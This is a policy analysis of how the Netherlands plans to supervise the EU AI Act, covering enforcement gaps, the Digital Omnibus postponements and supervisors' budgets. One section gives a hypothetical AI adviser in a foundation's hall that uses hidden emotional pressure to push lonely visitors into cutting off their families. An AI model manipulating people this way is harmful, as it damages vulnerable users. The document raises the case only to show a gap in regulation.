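The AI Act bans collecting photographs of faces from the internet to build a facial recognition database, but the AP cannot yet enforce the ban. The GDPR still applies, because a photograph of a recognisable person is personal data. The facial measurements that a company derives from the photograph to identify people are biometric data, which the GDPR protects more strictly.

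In September 2024, five months before the ban took effect, the AP fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million under the GDPR for building a database of this kind. It also imposed penalty payments of up to €5.1 million in case the company did not stop. The gap makes little difference in this example. Under the AI Act the scraping itself would be enough, whereas under the GDPR the AP has to show that the company had no valid reason to use the data. That is not hard to show for a database of billions of faces. It is harder to collect a fine from a company with no office in the EU, and the bill would not solve that.

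The same reasoning partly covers "nudifier" apps, since an app that undresses a real woman in a photograph uses her personal data. But the new ban also concerns the design of general image generators. Under the Omnibus, a provider breaks it if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Parliament and the Council mention filters, training a model to refuse, and ways to report misuse. Judging such safeguards requires testing the generator, which is a market surveillance authority's job, while a privacy investigation more naturally starts from the photograph.

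#### A banned practice that does not

Article 5 of the AI Act also bans systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Such manipulation does not always involve personal data.

A hypothetical foundation has an AI adviser on a screen in its entrance hall. The adviser asks for no names and saves nothing. It uses hidden emotional pressure to persuade lonely visitors to cut off contact with their families, and some of these visitors suffer serious psychological harm.

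The AP can do little under the GDPR because the foundation cannot identify the visitors. The foundation sells nothing, so the ACM has no misleading sales practice to investigate. The foundation is also not a financial firm, and the screen is not dangerous as a product. If the same adviser sold food supplements in a web shop, the ACM could already intervene.

A visitor could still sue the foundation, but would have to show both the content of the conversation and that the adviser was built or used to manipulate. The adviser keeps no record of its conversations. With the powers in the bill, the AP could demand the documentation, test the adviser under a false identity and order the foundation to switch it off. Without those powers, there is a gap in enforcement for this kind of case. Nobody can say how common such cases are, since no authority has the task of looking for them.

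### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The EU published it on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). That was six days before the requirements for most high-risk systems would have started to apply.

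The table shows the main dates and who could enforce each rule in the Netherlands in early December 2026. It omits the AI systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises itself, which the gap does not affect.

| Applies from | Rule | Enforcer for Dutch cases in December 2026 | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First group of prohibited practices | None | No postponement |
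| 2 February 2025 | AI literacy | None | Weaker duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models | European Commission, with power to fine since 2 August 2026 | No postponement |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency obligations | None | Four extra months for marking by older generative systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking by those older systems | None | New date |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on fake intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None under the AI Act | New bans |
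| 2 August 2027 | At least one national regulatory sandbox | Not yet due | Postponed by a year |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III | Not yet needed | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | Not yet needed | Postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The extra time for generative systems applied only to the duty to mark synthetic images, sound, video and text in a form that machines can detect. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, notes that the other transparency obligations were not postponed. A company that published a deepfake in September 2026 therefore already had to disclose that it was one.

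The postponement closes the largest part of the gap for now. Without it, every Dutch employer with a CV-screening tool and every school with proctoring software would have had duties since August that nobody could enforce. The gap remains for the bans and the transparency obligations, and two more bans took effect on 2 December.

The AI Act's right to an explanation of a decision made with a high-risk system has not been postponed, but it presumably has no practical effect before December 2027, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed.

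The new dates also exempt some products for longer than the table suggests. If the maker of a hiring tool lawfully sells the first copy before the requirements apply, it may keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting them. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union confirm that one copy is enough until the design changes significantly. The maker must then comply fully. Software changes often, so this exception may matter less for a hiring tool than for a medical device, but the AP will have to establish when each product first went on sale and what its maker has changed since.

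#### Breaches during the gap

Once the law takes effect, the AP could order the web shop to identify its chatbot as AI and fine the shop if the breach continued. It probably could not fine the shop for the months before the law took effect. The Dutch General Administrative Law Act allows a penalty only if a legal rule described both the offence and the penalty before the offence took place. The AP could argue that Article 99 of the AI Act has done so since August 2025, but that article leaves the rules on penalties to member states, and the Netherlands has not yet adopted them.

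A company that stops in time therefore runs little risk of a fine under the AI Act for what it does now. It may still have to pay damages, and it could be fined under another law.

### What the Omnibus changes in the bill

In a footnote to the April letter, Aerdts promised to include the Omnibus's changes in the bill where necessary and possible, which leaves the government with quite a lot to revise.

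Companies must still take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff, so the bill still needs a supervisor for this rule. The new Article 4 no longer requires companies to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, and it states that they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The Commission and the member states must help them.

The Omnibus moves machines from section A of Annex I to section B, where the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The Commission must write comparable requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. The NLA would still check the software that stops a factory robot, and the NVWA would still check the robot mower, but under machinery law and without the AI Act's fines. The government can take machines out of the bill's amendment to the Commodities Act. Both inspectorates still have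 other products to supervise, so the number of supervisors stays at ten.

The product inspectorates also lose some other work. Software that only improves a product's performance or convenience does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. Radio equipment that needs an outside inspection only because it might cause interference no longer meets the condition for high-risk AI. The radio equipment change mainly affects the RDI.

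VVD members asked whether the government would have the regulatory sandbox ready by August 2026. The deadline is now 2 August 2027, but the government may still miss it, because the sandbox in Article 4.1 of the bill depends on the law being in force. The AI Office may also set up its own sandbox for the systems it supervises.

Developers may now test high-risk AI in regulated products on real users outside a sandbox, which the Act previously allowed only for systems in Annex III. A maker of diagnostic software, for example, could submit a test plan to the IGJ. The government has to check that Article 4.2 of the bill gives the product supervisors the task of handling such plans. For products in section B, such as cars and now machines, a member state that wants to allow these tests must first adopt its own framework, which the bill does not contain, and notify the Commission.

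When one company develops both an AI system and its underlying model, the AI Office has sole authority over that system's developer and over users within the same group of companies. National authorities supervise other users. If a Dutch employer ranks applicants with an assistant that an American company built on its own model, the AI Office supervises the American company and the AP supervises the employer. Article 2.2 of the bill should make this division clear.

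National supervisors can use their country's single point of contact to ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office then has four months to announce that it will use its powers or explain why it will not. The bill would designate the RDI as the Dutch point of contact, so the RDI would have to pass on requests from the other supervisors as well as questions from the public. Until that designation, no Dutch body formally has this role.

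The government published its list of fundamental-rights authorities in 2024, but the Omnibus makes it difficult for them to start before the market surveillance authorities do. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights must now send requests for documentation under Article 77 to the market surveillance authority, which has to answer without undue delay. Until the Netherlands has such an authority, the Institute has nowhere to send these requests, though it can still use its powers under other laws.

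An organisation that certifies products can apply once for approval of both its product work and its AI work if the product law provides for this. The authority that approves its product work then also handles the AI part, unless the member state chooses another authority. The bill fits this arrangement because it gives both roles to the same ministers. Certifiers that already work under product law may also assess AI under certain conditions for 18 months, until late January 2028. The Dutch notifying authorities have until the product requirements apply in August 2028 to get ready.

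### Who pays for the supervision

Aerdts will submit the bill to the House only when it is "volledig van dekking voorzien", or fully funded. In Dutch budget language, *dekking* means that the government has found the money for an expense, possibly by taking it from something else. The letter mentions both extra money and new priorities within existing budgets. PRO members asked whether "fully funded" meant that supervisors would receive all the extra money they needed. The wording does not guarantee this, because the bill would also count as fully funded if the AP paid for AI supervision by handling fewer privacy complaints.

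PRO considered it unrealistic to expect the new work to cost little. D66 members asked whether the cabinet agreed that the new tasks must not put pressure on the existing ones. The CDA feared that the law would give supervisors tasks they lacked the money or specialists to carry out.

The AP's budget is a cause for concern. According to Monterie, it will fall by €3.1 million in 2027, to €56.8 million, a cut €3.8 million smaller than the government had planned a year earlier. Larger cuts follow from 2028, and by 2030 the budget is to be €49.4 million, about 17 per cent below its 2026 level before inflation. The AP says it needs €100 million.

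That last figure covers all the AP's work, so it is not an estimate of what the AI Act will cost, and an organisation asking for money has an interest in a high number. The trend in the AP's budget is more informative. The requirements for Annex III start to apply in December 2027, and the budget begins to fall faster in 2028, the first full year in which the AP would have to supervise schools, employers and benefit agencies under them.

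The intended supervisors have been working out what their new tasks will cost. The AFM expects to need more than the four posts in its budget, and it can recover its costs from financial firms. The AP and the inspectorates depend much more on the national budget.

During the debate on the economic affairs budget on 17 November 2026, El Boujdaini and Kathmann (2026), together with their colleague Zwinkels, proposed the motion *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s*. They noted that Article 70(3) of the AI Act obliges member states to give their supervisors adequate resources, and that the government had not yet reserved money from 2028 onwards for the authorities to supervise AI and monitor its effects on fundamental rights. They asked the government to establish what the supervision needs and to inform the House ahead of the 2027 *Voorjaarsnota*, the spring update of the national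 budget.

A motion does not bind the government even when the House adopts it, and this one calls for an inventory, not money. Its timing still matters because, if the government settles the funding only in the spring budget, it can hardly submit a fully funded bill before then.

### Where the bill stands in December 2026

In early December 2026, the bill had been through consultation but had not yet reached the House. In April, the Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering, the part of the ministry preparing the bill, planned to have a revised version ready for the council of ministers around the summer.

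That schedule was tight from the start. The AFM's assessment and the advice of the Council for the Judiciary arrived in June and July, and the final Omnibus, which the government also has to incorporate into the bill, appeared in late July. The motion of 17 November shows that funding from 2028 onward was still missing at that point, so the bill did not meet Aerdts's condition for submission. The House's document with the committee's questions does not yet include Aerdts's reply.

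The government has meanwhile published a broader plan, the *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (cabinet vision on AI, 2026), which Aerdts sent to the House by letter on 6 November. The letter opens with the argument that the choices the Netherlands makes now will determine how much influence it keeps over the technology. *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes a 28-page document about using the benefits of AI, controlling the country's reliance on foreign powers and strengthening national security. The cabinet is investing €120 million in infrastructure, safety and support for smaller companies, according to IO+'s *Kabinet kiest eigen AI-koers met 120 miljoen euro* (2026).

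Some of the money for safety could in principle help supervisors. But according to the motion, which came eleven days after the vision, there was still no money reserved for them from 2028. CDA members had asked how the supervision would fit the ambition to lead in responsible AI, which includes having independent supervisors. A plan that funds infrastructure first is at best a partial answer to their question.

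The next important date is 2 December 2027. If the government secures the funding in the spring of 2027 and has dealt with the Council of State's advice by then, the House and the Senate would have roughly half a year to pass the bill, including a summer recess. That could be enough for a bill that mostly carries out EU law, but with ten supervisors and seven members of the government involved, parliament has a lot to discuss. The sandbox deadline in August looks harder to meet.

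The draft's article on entry into force is still blank. The government could shorten the gap by letting parts of the law take effect at different times, as Dutch laws often allow. The AP could then start with the bans and the transparency obligations, which already apply, before the ministers have assigned the supervision of power grids and credit models to the other supervisors. If the whole law has to wait for the last regulation and takes effect after December 2027, employers, schools and benefit agencies will have duties under the AI Act that no Dutch supervisor can enforce.
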